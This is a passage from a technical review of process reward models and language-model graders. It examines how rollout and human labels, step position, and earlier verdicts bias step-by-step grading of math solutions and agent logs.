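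These rates are invented, and the weakest assumption is that the chance of repair is constant. If completers fix mistakes only within a line or two, depth would matter only near the end. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* found that a numerical slip did about the same damage at steps 2, 3 and 4. That result fits either possibility, because even with the constant chance of repair assumed above, p falls only from 0.48 to 0.45 between steps 2 and 4.

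Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared where rollout labels and human labels put the first error in ProcessBench solutions. They produced the rollout labels by running eight completions per step with each of four open models. When a model was good at a question, its labels tended to put the error too late, though small displacements were more common than large ones. They attribute this to models repairing the first mistake and then failing as further errors accumulate. Labels that put the error too early came mainly from questions the model could rarely solve, where it often failed even from a correct step.

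### What PRMs learn from rollout labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once with an AI judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They used eight completions per step and discarded everything after the first step with no successful completion. For comparison, they trained a third PRM on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

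| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Error-free GSM8K solutions accepted | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 91.2% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 46.5 | 99.0% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 95.3% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on rollouts reported errors in more than half of the error-free olympiad solutions. Ding and colleagues' result would predict this, because many sound steps on hard problems get bad labels. The ranking of the three PRMs reverses in best-of-8 selection, but their scores there differ by only a point, and a majority vote did better than all three (66.2%).

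Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also looked at which step PRMs scored lowest. For four public PRMs, it was the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. If every position were equally likely, the figure for ten-step solutions would be 10%. This matters most when developers rank solutions by their lowest step score. The researchers attribute the pattern to developers tuning these PRMs for best-of-N selection, which turned them into graders of final answers.

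Rollout labels could produce the same pattern. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right. Earlier labels are less clear-cut because a completion can recover from a mistake and still reach the right answer. But rollouts can't be the only cause, since two of the four PRMs learned from labels on whole responses. The count also includes responses with wrong answers, whose final step may deserve the lowest score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRMs only on solutions where the rollouts and an AI judge agreed on the location of the error, and those PRMs gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

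### More sound steps than faulty ones

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes PRMs' leniency to the surplus of positive labels. It reports that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K mark the step as correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct. The imbalance is probably larger than these figures suggest. A phase 2 solution can have at most one negative label, so the 75,000 solutions and the small first phase contain at most about 92,000 negative labels, or 11% of the 800,000. Most of the remaining 26.9% are presumably neutral, and Lightman and colleagues treat neutral steps as positive when they score solutions.

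The paper argues that cross-entropy training amplifies the leniency that comes from such data. Its remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that follow the same earlier text. If r⁺ is the score of the better step and r⁻ that of the worse one, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Because both steps occupy the same position, the PRM can't reduce the loss by learning that late steps are usually good or bad.

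Existing labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and used it as the worse option at an earlier point. For example, in solving a quadratic equation, it would be wrong to write the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs. They dropped the pairs in which the PRM preferred the worse step and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

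The borrowed steps make the labels depend on position again, because a true statement can now be labeled a bad step only because it comes too early. The method can also penalize a step that doesn't come too early. In the earlier solution for x² + 2x, computing 2x = 6 is as good a second step as computing x² = 9, but this method could label it as worse.

On PRMBench, PRISM reduced false positives (faulty steps that the PRM approves) from 69.3% to 47.1%. Ordinary training on the larger dataset reduced them only to 67.0%, so most of the reduction came from the method. But the PRM also rejected 12.7% of sound steps, up from 4.3%. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, d′ is about 1.21 both before and after, so the PRM became stricter without getting better at separating sound steps from faulty ones. However, the paper's own curves show fewer errors than the original PRM over a range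 of thresholds, and the overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0.

On ProcessBench, the F1 score barely changed for GSM8K (81.8 to 82.4) and MATH (77.2 to 77.0), but fell for OlympiadBench (66.7 to 64.8). On MATH, the PRM located the first error more often (67.0% to 72.6%) but accepted fewer error-free solutions (91.1% to 82.0%).

The results for selection and search were better, with accuracy rising by up to 33% in best-of-N selection and by up to 22% when the PRM guided a search step by step. The paper explains these gains with a theorem. If a fraction p of solutions are correct and the grader approves a fraction α of the incorrect ones, best-of-N accuracy can't exceed p / [p + (1 − p)α], however large N is. According to the paper, wrongly rejecting correct solutions only slows the approach to this limit, but the proof covers only graders that never approve incorrect ones. When a grader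 makes both kinds of mistake, wrongful rejections also lower the limit.

The researchers also used PRISM's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was higher than that of a model trained on the original PRM's scores on GSM8K (42.5% versus 31.2%) and MATH-500 (15.8% versus 14.2%). It was slightly lower on two harder benchmarks, Minerva (5.9% versus 6.3%) and OlympiadBench (4.0% versus 5.0%).

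### Order effects among the labelers

Human labels can depend on order. Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). With both questions on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. The results also depended on the order of the questions, and in one order the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

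Item order can also matter. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator felt inclined to give texts lower subjectivity scores after seeing several highly subjective ones in a row. This is a contrast effect, though the evidence is one person's impression. The paper cites similar findings for emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech, the last from a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators label offensive language differently, lists item order among the influences it did not account for.

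None of this research involved reasoning steps, and Lightman and colleagues report no test for order effects in PRM800K, so the size of any such effect in step labels is unknown. It may be smaller than for hate speech, because questions of fact are less sensitive to order than questions of opinion. However, deciding whether a step is neutral or positive is closer to a matter of opinion than deciding whether it is correct.

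The PRM800K labelers had a reason to become stricter toward the end of a solution. They knew the correct final answer, and most of the solutions they saw in phase 2 were wrong. A labeler who nears the end of a solution with a wrong answer without finding a mistake knows there must be one, and may reject a step that would have passed earlier in the solution. Withholding the correct answer from half the labelers would test this. Giving each labeler the solutions in a different random order would show whether one solution affects the labels on the next.

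## How scores and errors change along a trace

Training labels can bias a grader in different directions, and tests of finished graders also give mixed results. On one benchmark, some PRMs catch late errors more often than early ones, while another PRM does relatively badly on late errors. The largest effect so far is in GPT-5-mini, a prompted grader, which rejected sound steps far more often near the end of a trace.

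Most of these tests count only how many faulty steps a grader rejects at each position, so they can't distinguish a grader that is better at telling faulty steps from correct ones from a grader that simply rejects more steps.

### Two results from the same benchmark

Song and colleagues measured how often graders rejected the faulty steps in PRMBench at each position from step 2 to step 11. PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, gradually improved as the faulty step came later. Proprietary language models, prompted to act as graders, did about equally well at every position.

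*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* reports that PRMs are weak on late steps in the same benchmark. It compares two graders that have the same architecture but were trained on different labels. One, which it calls the PRM, learned from DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on whether each step was correct. The other, a value model, learned to estimate the chance that the solution would end in the right answer. The PRM was better than the value model at detecting early errors but worse at detecting late ones.

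Part of the conflict comes from using "PRM" for different kinds of grader. Math-Shepherd learned from rollouts, which estimate the chance of success, and the bi-directional paper classes such graders as value models. Math-Shepherd's good results on late errors therefore agree with those of the value model. This doesn't explain ReasonEval-7B's results, because it judges whether steps are valid and whether they are redundant. So one grader of correctness improves along the trace, while another falls behind a value model. The two papers still disagree, although the second result doesn't require the PRM's own detection rate to fall, since a level rate would also fall behind a rising one.

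Training on rollout labels should make a grader better at detecting late errors than early ones. In the earlier example of a 12-step solution, the slip 7 × 8 = 54 had an expected soft label of 0.48 at step 2 and 0.10 at step 11. A grader that reproduced these labels would reject both slips at a threshold of 0.5, but only the late one at a threshold of 0.4. The steepness of a detection curve can therefore depend on the threshold.

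A value model can also get credit for errors it hasn't detected. PRMBench solutions contain about two faulty steps each, so a late faulty step often follows an earlier one. Once the first faulty step has lowered the estimated chance of success, the estimate should stay low, and the model will reject the second whatever it contains. It will also tend to reject the sound steps in between, but a curve that covers only faulty steps leaves those rejections out.

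The kinds of error also change along the trace. The circular arguments planted by Song and colleagues first appear at step 4.9 on average, and the 14 open PRMs average a score of 52.9 on them. For false statements made with great confidence, the averages are step 11.4 and a score of 64.2. Across the eight kinds of planted error, average position and average score correlate at 0.74. The open PRMs may therefore score higher on late errors because those errors are of easier kinds. However, the correlation is 0.63 for the proprietary models, which did no better on late errors, so the mix of errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

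### Where graders place the errors

Another way to look for a position effect is to compare where a grader reports errors with where they occur. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,995 flawed solutions. On average, a solution has 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are faulty, and the first error comes at step 4.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the prompted grader o3-mini reported errors that were concentrated later than the true ones, while those Math-Shepherd reported were concentrated earlier.

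Li and colleagues interpret the later reports as a delay in detecting early errors. In one of their examples, a solution to a differential equation never uses a given point to find the constant C. The omission is in step 2, but the PRM flags only step 5, where the missing constant makes the result wrong. Left-to-right reading would explain this delay in a PRM. But o3-mini, a prompted grader, showed the same shift, so left-to-right reading can't be the only cause.

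The kind of error is again confounded with its position. Li and colleagues grouped the errors by the type of reasoning in the faulty step. The scores below are unweighted averages over the kinds of error within each reasoning type, on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

| Type of reasoning | Average first error | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | Step 1.5 | 52.7 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
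| Breaking it into parts | Step 3.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| Gathering information | Step 3.1 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Deducing a conclusion | Step 5.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Checking earlier work | Step 6.9 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Combining conclusions | Step 7.2 | 67.4 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

All three graders do worse on the types of error that come early. This may be because a missing part of a plan is hard to notice wherever it happens, and a final conclusion that contradicts the previous lines is easier to notice. Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contain too few examples of planning and too many of deduction. If they are right, a planning error near the end of a solution should be as hard to catch as one at the start, but nobody seems to have tested this.

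Math-Shepherd may report errors early simply because it rejects many sound steps. It rejected 26.7% of sound steps and 56.0% of faulty ones. An average solution has 5.7 sound steps and 3.0 faulty ones, so these rates give about 1.5 false alarms and 1.7 correct detections. Nearly half of its reports are thus false alarms. About two-thirds of the sound steps come before the first error, so even if the false alarms were spread evenly over sound steps, they would move its reports toward the start.

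Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected only 9.2% of sound steps, so false alarms make up a smaller share of its reports, about 29%. Its later reports probably come more from missed early errors than from false alarms on late steps.

### Judging a step and choosing the next one

In *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the trend depends on the task. They prompted 12 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to act as graders. In the step-judging task, the grader received a question, a complete solution and the correct answer, and gave each step a score from −1 to +1. In the search task, it received only the question and the steps so far, and had to pick the right next step from two candidates.

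As the error moved later in the solution, performance on the search task generally declined, while performance on step judging changed little and improved for some models. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate or that the number of possible paths grows as the solution gets longer. They also suggest that graders may become more confident in judging individual steps with more context.

In step judging, the grader can also check late steps against the correct answer, which is often only a line or two away. In the search task, it has neither the answer nor the rest of the solution.

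The decline in search is unusual because growing strictness can't easily cause it. A grader that becomes more suspicious of every step will rate both candidates lower but may still choose the same one. The decline therefore suggests that good steps became harder to tell from bad ones. But GPT-4o wrote the candidate steps, and the wrong ones may have been more plausible at later positions. Only about a tenth of the search questions are mathematical, and the rest cover science and common sense. MPBench also tested no trained PRMs, so the results aren't direct evidence about them.

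### GPT-5-mini on 594,690 steps

The most detailed results for a prompted grader come from Murugaboopathy and colleagues, who compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels in PRM800K. Their settings list the exact model as gpt-5.4-mini. The grader's prompt included all earlier steps. Signed bias is the share of steps the grader calls sound minus the share experts call sound, so a negative value means the grader is too strict.

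| Part of the trace | Steps | Experts: sound | GPT-5-mini: sound | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| Second fifth | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
| Third fifth | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |

The experts' approval rate hardly changes, while GPT-5-mini's falls by 32.5 points. The last fifth holds only 8% of the steps, but the bias already moves by almost 20 points across the first four fifths, which are much closer in size to one another.

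If positions start at 0, as the step counts suggest, the last fifth of a solution with five to nine steps contains only the final step, which usually states the answer. The drop from −17.2 to −32.2 may therefore reflect how GPT-5-mini treats answers as much as how it treats late steps.

The breakdown by type of step is consistent with this. The table gives the signed bias in points.

| Type of step | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
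|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −6.7 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | +2.9 | −1.0 | −3.4 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −9.2 | −12.9 | −19.7 | −27.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −0.9 | −15.1 | −16.7 | −30.2 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −7.7 | −13.8 | −21.0 | −34.4 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | +1.0 | −3.3 | −10.4 | −43.9 |

The bias becomes more negative from each fifth to the next for every type, so a change in the mix of types can't explain the overall trend. It is largest for restatements in the last fifth, such as "Thus the answer is 42." Restatements show less bias than computation or inference from the second fifth to the fourth, and a gradual increase in suspicion would not by itself explain the sudden 33.5-point drop that follows. However, GPT-5-mini classified the steps itself. In a sample of 200 steps, labels from GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, matched only 27%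 of GPT-5-mini's restatement labels and 12% of its verification labels, so the rows for those two types are less reliable than the row for computation.

### Why GPT-5-mini might reject late steps

Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three causes. The grader may grow more suspicious as it reads more steps, it may confuse a step's soundness with the correctness of the final answer, or it may penalise late steps for being longer and more complex. They did not test these causes separately, but their figures make some more plausible than others.

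Step length can explain little of the trend. The signed bias is between −6.7 and −10.1 points for steps of up to 200 characters and about −30 points for longer ones, but only 18,008 steps (3%) are longer than that. Even if all of them were in the last fifth, the shorter steps there would need an average bias of about −34 points to produce that fifth's average of −32.2, so they must also have a large negative bias.

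The effect of the amount of earlier text is harder to assess. In a side experiment, Murugaboopathy and colleagues replaced the earlier steps in the prompt with labelled examples from other solutions. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.0%, and the share of steps that GPT-5-mini approved fell from 82.5% to 56.5%. Putting the earlier steps back alongside the examples raised accuracy to 69.9%. Removing context therefore made the grader stricter, though it should have made it more lenient if context itself were the cause of strictness. But these figures are averages over all positions, and a long solution might still have a different effect from a short one.

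Confusion with the final answer would explain the bias on late restatements. It less convincingly explains the decline between the first and fourth fifths, where few steps state an answer. Both this confusion and a more gradual effect may affect how the last step is graded. To separate the two, a researcher could cut each solution just before its answer, or add neutral lines after the answer, and grade the same steps again.

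### What the human labels can and can't explain

Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted a step as sound only if its label was positive, so neutral steps counted as unsound. If GPT-5-mini rightly called a correct but unhelpful step sound, the comparison would record this as leniency. Neutral labels can therefore make a grader look too lenient but not too strict. They may explain the positive bias for early restatements and verification steps, which often add nothing new. They can't explain the negative bias near the end, and may hide some of it.

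This version of the data may also have few neutral labels left. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that 73.1% of the labels in PRM800K are positive, compared with 91.3% in the version that Murugaboopathy and colleagues used. Their filtering seems to have removed most of the non-positive labels. If it removed more of them at some positions than at others, it would also have changed the experts' approval rates by position.

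Mistakes by the human labelers could make GPT-5-mini look too strict. But to explain all of the bias in the last fifth, the labelers would have to have wrongly approved about a third of the steps there. That many mistakes are unlikely, because the labelers knew the correct answer and were looking for the first mistake.

Results on ProcessBench give more reason for caution, because GPT-5-mini separates sound from unsound steps much better there than on PRM800K. It is too strict on ProcessBench as well, by 13.0 points overall. Its accuracy, signed bias and F1 score for unsound steps together imply that it rejected about 78% of unsound steps and 18% of sound ones. In a sample of 1,000 PRM800K steps, it rejected 21.4% of unsound steps and 15.7% of sound ones, only slightly better than rejecting steps at random.

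Lightman and colleagues chose many of the PRM800K solutions because an earlier PRM had rated them highly even though they were wrong, so the errors may be unusually convincing. Some of the labels may also be a poor fit for the question put to GPT-5-mini. ProcessBench would be a good dataset for repeating the analysis by position, because at least three experts agreed on each label.

### A milder pattern in GLM-5.2

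GLM-5.2 shows a similar bias, but a weaker one. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared it with GPT-5-mini on the same 1,000 steps.

| | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| Overall signed bias | −7.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Bias on computation steps | −14.6 points | −2.0 points |
| Bias on verification steps | −11.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Correlation of bias with position | −0.25 | −0.12 |
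| Correlation of bias with length | −0.03 | −0.08 |

A correlation of −0.12 over 1,000 steps is unlikely to be chance, so GLM-5.2 probably also becomes stricter relative to the experts as the trace goes on. Its overall bias is small, but a grader can look well calibrated over a whole dataset when leniency on early steps cancels out strictness on late ones. Only two models were tested, so it is too early to say how common the pattern is among prompted graders.

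### Long agent logs

Mathematical solutions in these benchmarks usually have around ten steps. An AI agent that browses the web and runs programs can take many more, and when it fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

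Zhang and colleagues gave these logs to language models in three ways. In whole-log judging, the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and step. In step-by-step judging, it receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

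The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. On the collection's only hand-built system, the best method found the right step in 8.77% of runs. The task is also difficult for people. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these through discussion.

These accuracy figures don't show whether models judge early and late steps differently, and two of the methods can create a position effect on their own. A step-by-step judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, wherever they are, would accept all four steps before an error at step 5 in 81% of logs, but all 29 steps before an error at step 30 in only 23%. Its accuracy would fall steeply with depth even though it judges every step equally well.

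The definition of a decisive error makes this worse. An agent may enter a poor search term at step 3, correct it at step 5, and misread a table at step 12. A step-by-step judge that stops at step 3 has found a real mistake, but the benchmark marks its answer wrong because the decisive error is at step 12.

In binary search, a small preference for one half can compound with each split. For example, a judge searching a 64-step log might always recognise an error in the later half but miss one in five errors in the earlier half. It would always find an error at the last step, but would find one at the first step only 26% of the time, because it would have to choose the earlier half correctly six times in a row. Whole-log judging avoids both problems, but it may be affected by any weakness in how the model uses the middle of a long text.

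Xu and Gao's audit showed that in newer agent benchmarks, the faulty step can be the last one so often that a model with a strong preference for late steps would score well. A position bias can therefore raise overall accuracy on these logs as easily as lower it.

### Do graders become stricter with depth?

Graders becoming stricter as a trace gets longer could explain many of these results. Such a grader would accept early errors and reject sound steps that come late. If this explanation is right, the grader should reject more sound steps and more incorrect ones toward the end of a trace, while its ability to tell them apart stays about the same.

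GPT-5-mini is the only grader here with enough published figures to test both predictions, at least roughly. If experts approve a share p of the steps in one part of the trace, the grader approves a share q, and the two agree on a share a, then the share that both approve is

(p + q + a − 1) / 2.

In the last fifth, p is 0.921, q is 0.599 and a is 0.588, so both approve 55.4% of steps. Out of every 100 steps, GPT-5-mini rejects 36.7 of the 92.1 sound ones (40%) and 3.4 of the 7.9 unsound ones (43%). The same calculation gives the other rows.

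| Part of the trace | Agreement with experts | Sound steps rejected | Unsound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 84.2% | 7% | 10% |
| Second fifth | 83.0% | 11% | 16% |
| Third fifth | 78.0% | 17% | 24% |
| Fourth fifth | 71.0% | 25% | 32% |
| Last fifth | 58.8% | 40% | 43% |

GPT-5-mini rejects both sound and unsound steps more often later in the trace, so the fourfold rise in the last column doesn't show that it gets better at catching errors. In signal detection terms, its discrimination (d′) stays close to zero, at about 0.2 in the first fifth and 0.1 in the last, while its threshold (c) falls from about 1.4 to 0.2. The figures in the last column are the least certain, because few late steps are unsound and the agreement figures appear to come from a much smaller sample than the approval rates. But the rise in rejected sound steps is much too large to be an artefact of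 the sample.

The other results offer weaker tests, because they usually cover only one of the two predictions.

| Grader and test | Catches more late errors? | Rejects more late sound steps? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini on PRM800K | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 on PRM800K | Unknown | Probably |
| Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B on PRMBench | Yes | Unknown |
| Proprietary models on PRMBench | No | Unknown |
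| PRM with correctness labels on PRMBench | Unclear, but it catches fewer than a value model | Unknown |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini on Socratic-PRMBench | Probably | Unknown |
| Math-Shepherd on Socratic-PRMBench | Unknown | Probably not |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on Mittal and Arike's planted errors | Yes | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same planted errors | No | Unknown |

Math-Shepherd is one exception. In PRMBench it catches more errors late, as expected if graders grow stricter along the trace, but in Socratic-PRMBench too many of its error reports fall on early steps. Rollout labels could explain both results. In the 12-step example, the expected label rose along the trace for a sound step and fell for a faulty one. A grader that learned these labels would give more false alarms early and catch more errors late. It would get better at telling sound steps from faulty ones along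 the trace, without becoming stricter overall.

Results for proprietary models on PRMBench stay level across steps, which is evidence against the idea that all prompted graders get stricter as a trace goes on. These results don't necessarily contradict those for GPT-5-mini. The PRMBench curves use step numbers and cover only steps 2 to 11, while Murugaboopathy and colleagues measured each step's position relative to the length of the trace, which groups final answers in the last fifth. The models also differ, and the results for GLM-5.2 show that the effect can be much weaker in one model than in another.

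The decline on MPBench's search task needs a separate explanation, because a stricter grader can still choose the better of two steps. Discrimination may get worse with depth in that task, improve with depth in PRMs that learn from rollouts, and hardly change in GPT-5-mini. PRMBench has a label for every step, so researchers could plot false alarms beside the existing detection curves without collecting new data. The comparison would show whether ReasonEval-7B gets better at recognising late errors or just approves fewer late steps.

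## Earlier verdicts and the timing of judgment

A grader that judges a trace step by step often has its own earlier verdicts in its input. By step 3, for example, the input may include "step 1 correct, step 2 correct", and these verdicts can affect the next one even if they are wrong. Verdicts accumulate as the trace goes on, so they are another possible reason that scores change with position.

### How a verdict enters the input

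Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a process reward model that writes a critique of each step, and a short program to check it, before giving a verdict. Leaving out the program's output, its score for step t is

r_t = P(Yes | q, s_1, …, s_t, v_1, …, v_t),

where q is the problem, the s terms are the steps and the v terms are the critiques. The score in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* depends only on the problem and the steps. Rewriting the critique of step 2 could therefore change GenPRM's score for step 3, but it could not change the other model's score, because that model never reads a critique.

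GenPRM can also write several chains of critiques for the same solution and average their scores. With eight chains, the 7-billion-parameter version raised its average F1 score on ProcessBench from 75.2 to 80.5. Each chain has its own history of critiques, so averaging should cancel out accidental effects of one verdict on the next, but it can't cancel out a bias in the same direction in every chain.

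### Assimilation, contrast and inheritance

After a rejection, a grader rejects a sound step more often under assimilation and less often under contrast. A grader may also reject a step because it uses a wrong result, and this is justified inheritance when the grading standard makes the rejection correct.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with solutions by leading models, counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect. Under that rule, a long run of rejections after an early error can be correct, even though it looks just like assimilation. The grading prompt in *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, tells the grader to judge each step independently, but then to mark a later step wrong if it depends on a wrong one. The prompt in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* counts every step after the first error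 as incorrect, so a grader following it would reject even a sound step that doesn't depend on the error.

Benchmarks that score only the first error, such as ProcessBench, can't show how a rejection affects the next verdict. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps after an approval and 30% after a rejection. It has a 65% chance of reporting at least one error in a sound ten-step trace, the same as if it rejected 10% in both cases. The higher rate after rejections raises the average number of rejected steps from 1.0 to 1.2, but ProcessBench would not measure this difference.

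Some graders never judge a step after rejecting an earlier one. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) prompts the model to critique each step in turn and stop at the first incorrect one, so the only earlier verdicts it can read are approvals. If approvals make further approvals more likely, the grader will become more lenient as it moves through the trace. If they instead make rejection more likely, which would be a contrast effect, it will become stricter.

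### The switched-verdict test

An experimenter can separate these effects by changing the verdict on an earlier step while leaving all the steps the same, if one later step uses that earlier step's result and another does not. In the earlier solution for x² + 2x, step 3 (2x = 6) does not use step 2 (x² = 9), but step 4 adds the two results. All three steps are correct. The experimenter writes "correct" after step 2 in one run and "incorrect" in another, keeps the other verdicts the same, and compares how the grader judges steps 3 and 4 in the two runs.

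| Effect of the earlier verdict | Step 3, which does not use step 2 | Step 4, which uses step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change |
| Assimilation | More rejections after "incorrect" | More rejections after "incorrect" |
| Contrast | Fewer rejections after "incorrect" | Fewer rejections after "incorrect" |
| Inheritance | No change | More rejections after "incorrect" |

If only step 4's score changes, the grader has accepted a false verdict on step 2 and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. If the scores for steps 3 and 4 both change, the shift at step 3 measures assimilation or contrast, and any extra shift at step 4 measures inheritance, provided that assimilation or contrast is about equally strong at both steps. This test works only if the prompt doesn't tell the grader to reject everything after the first error.

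A third run with a neutral mark after step 2 would show whether approvals make the grader more lenient or rejections make it stricter. The test also needs faulty versions of the judged steps, such as 2x = 8, because a change in strictness can otherwise look like a change in discrimination. The test is easiest to run on graders that write only verdicts. If the grader writes a critique first, switching only the verdict makes it contradict the critique, and rewriting the critique changes much more than the verdict.

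No published study seems to have run this test on a reasoning trace. The closest experiments use scores for different qualities of one text, earlier verdicts on the same item, or labels on other traces.

### Several answers in one output

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the high correlation to anchoring on the earlier score. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because GPT-4 might have given similar scores in separate prompts too, if its general impression of a summary affected both.

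They also tested coherence in each of the four positions in the output and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. Later scores agreed somewhat less with the experts', but the decline was small and uneven. Both models date from 2023.

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compares separate and joint answers directly, although the task is not grading. Language models saw a few points on an unknown curve and predicted its value at other places, either in separate prompts or in one output. Predictions from a single output were more coherent with one another but less faithful to the points shown. They could also look confident within one run and still vary between runs. If step verdicts behave the same way, a list written in one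 output will look more consistent than separate verdicts without being more accurate.

Answer order can also change how biased a model appears. *DERELAB* (2026) asks models whether a conclusion follows after an update and what effect the update has on it. When six models answered the second question first, measured confirmation bias grew in several of them. For Gemma-4-MoE, it rose from −0.007, effectively none, to 0.259. The swap changed the order of the questions as well as the answers, so the increase may not be due to the model's first answer.

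### An earlier verdict on the same item

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores with this information than without it, by between 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.71 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

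It is less certain that the models were drawn toward the number itself. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the probabilities of its score digits hardly changed whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, though, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. Part of the effect may therefore be a reaction to being told that the text had failed before. All the prior scores were low, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise the new score. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that shifts toward an anchor are common in language models but vary in size from model to model.

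Kapetanovic and colleagues came closer to testing a switched verdict, using 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had sorted the messages into three classes, and an older AI classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 classified the messages again, with or without a wrong label in the prompt. This label was the older classifier's own mistake for the 222 messages it had got wrong, and was chosen at random for the other 219.

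| Messages | GPT-4.1 correct with no earlier label | GPT-4.1 correct with a wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| 222 that the classifier got wrong | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| 219 that the classifier got right | 76.3% | 68.5% |

GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages in the second group correctly when it saw no earlier label. When it saw the wrong label, it switched to it for 17 of them (10.2%). In the first group, it agreed with the classifier's mistake 65.8% of the time without seeing it and 81.5% of the time after seeing it. Most of the agreement between the two verdicts therefore did not come from anchoring, and some of the 0.979 correlation that Stureborg and colleagues found may not have either.

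These results concern a second verdict on the same item, not a verdict on the next step, so they are most relevant to graders that review their own verdicts. Under the final prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026), the model reviews its verdicts on all the steps, then answers "true" if it confirmed every step and "false" if any step contained errors or it notices a new inconsistency. The model can add an objection at this stage, but the prompt includes no explicit way to withdraw a mistaken one.

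### Verdicts that spread between traces

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides the clearest evidence of assimilation on reasoning traces, although the influence runs from one trace to another. Its method, uPRM, trains a process reward model without any human labels or known answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first rates how plausible each step is as the first error. To rate step j, the researchers put a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step j, then compute

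log P(− after step j) + the sum of log P(+ after step t) for all t < j.

The model reads all the earlier marks when it assigns each probability. The rating for an error at step 6 therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to a "−" after five "+" marks. If a run of "+" marks makes another one more likely whatever the step contains, late errors will get ratings that are too low. The paper doesn't test for this.

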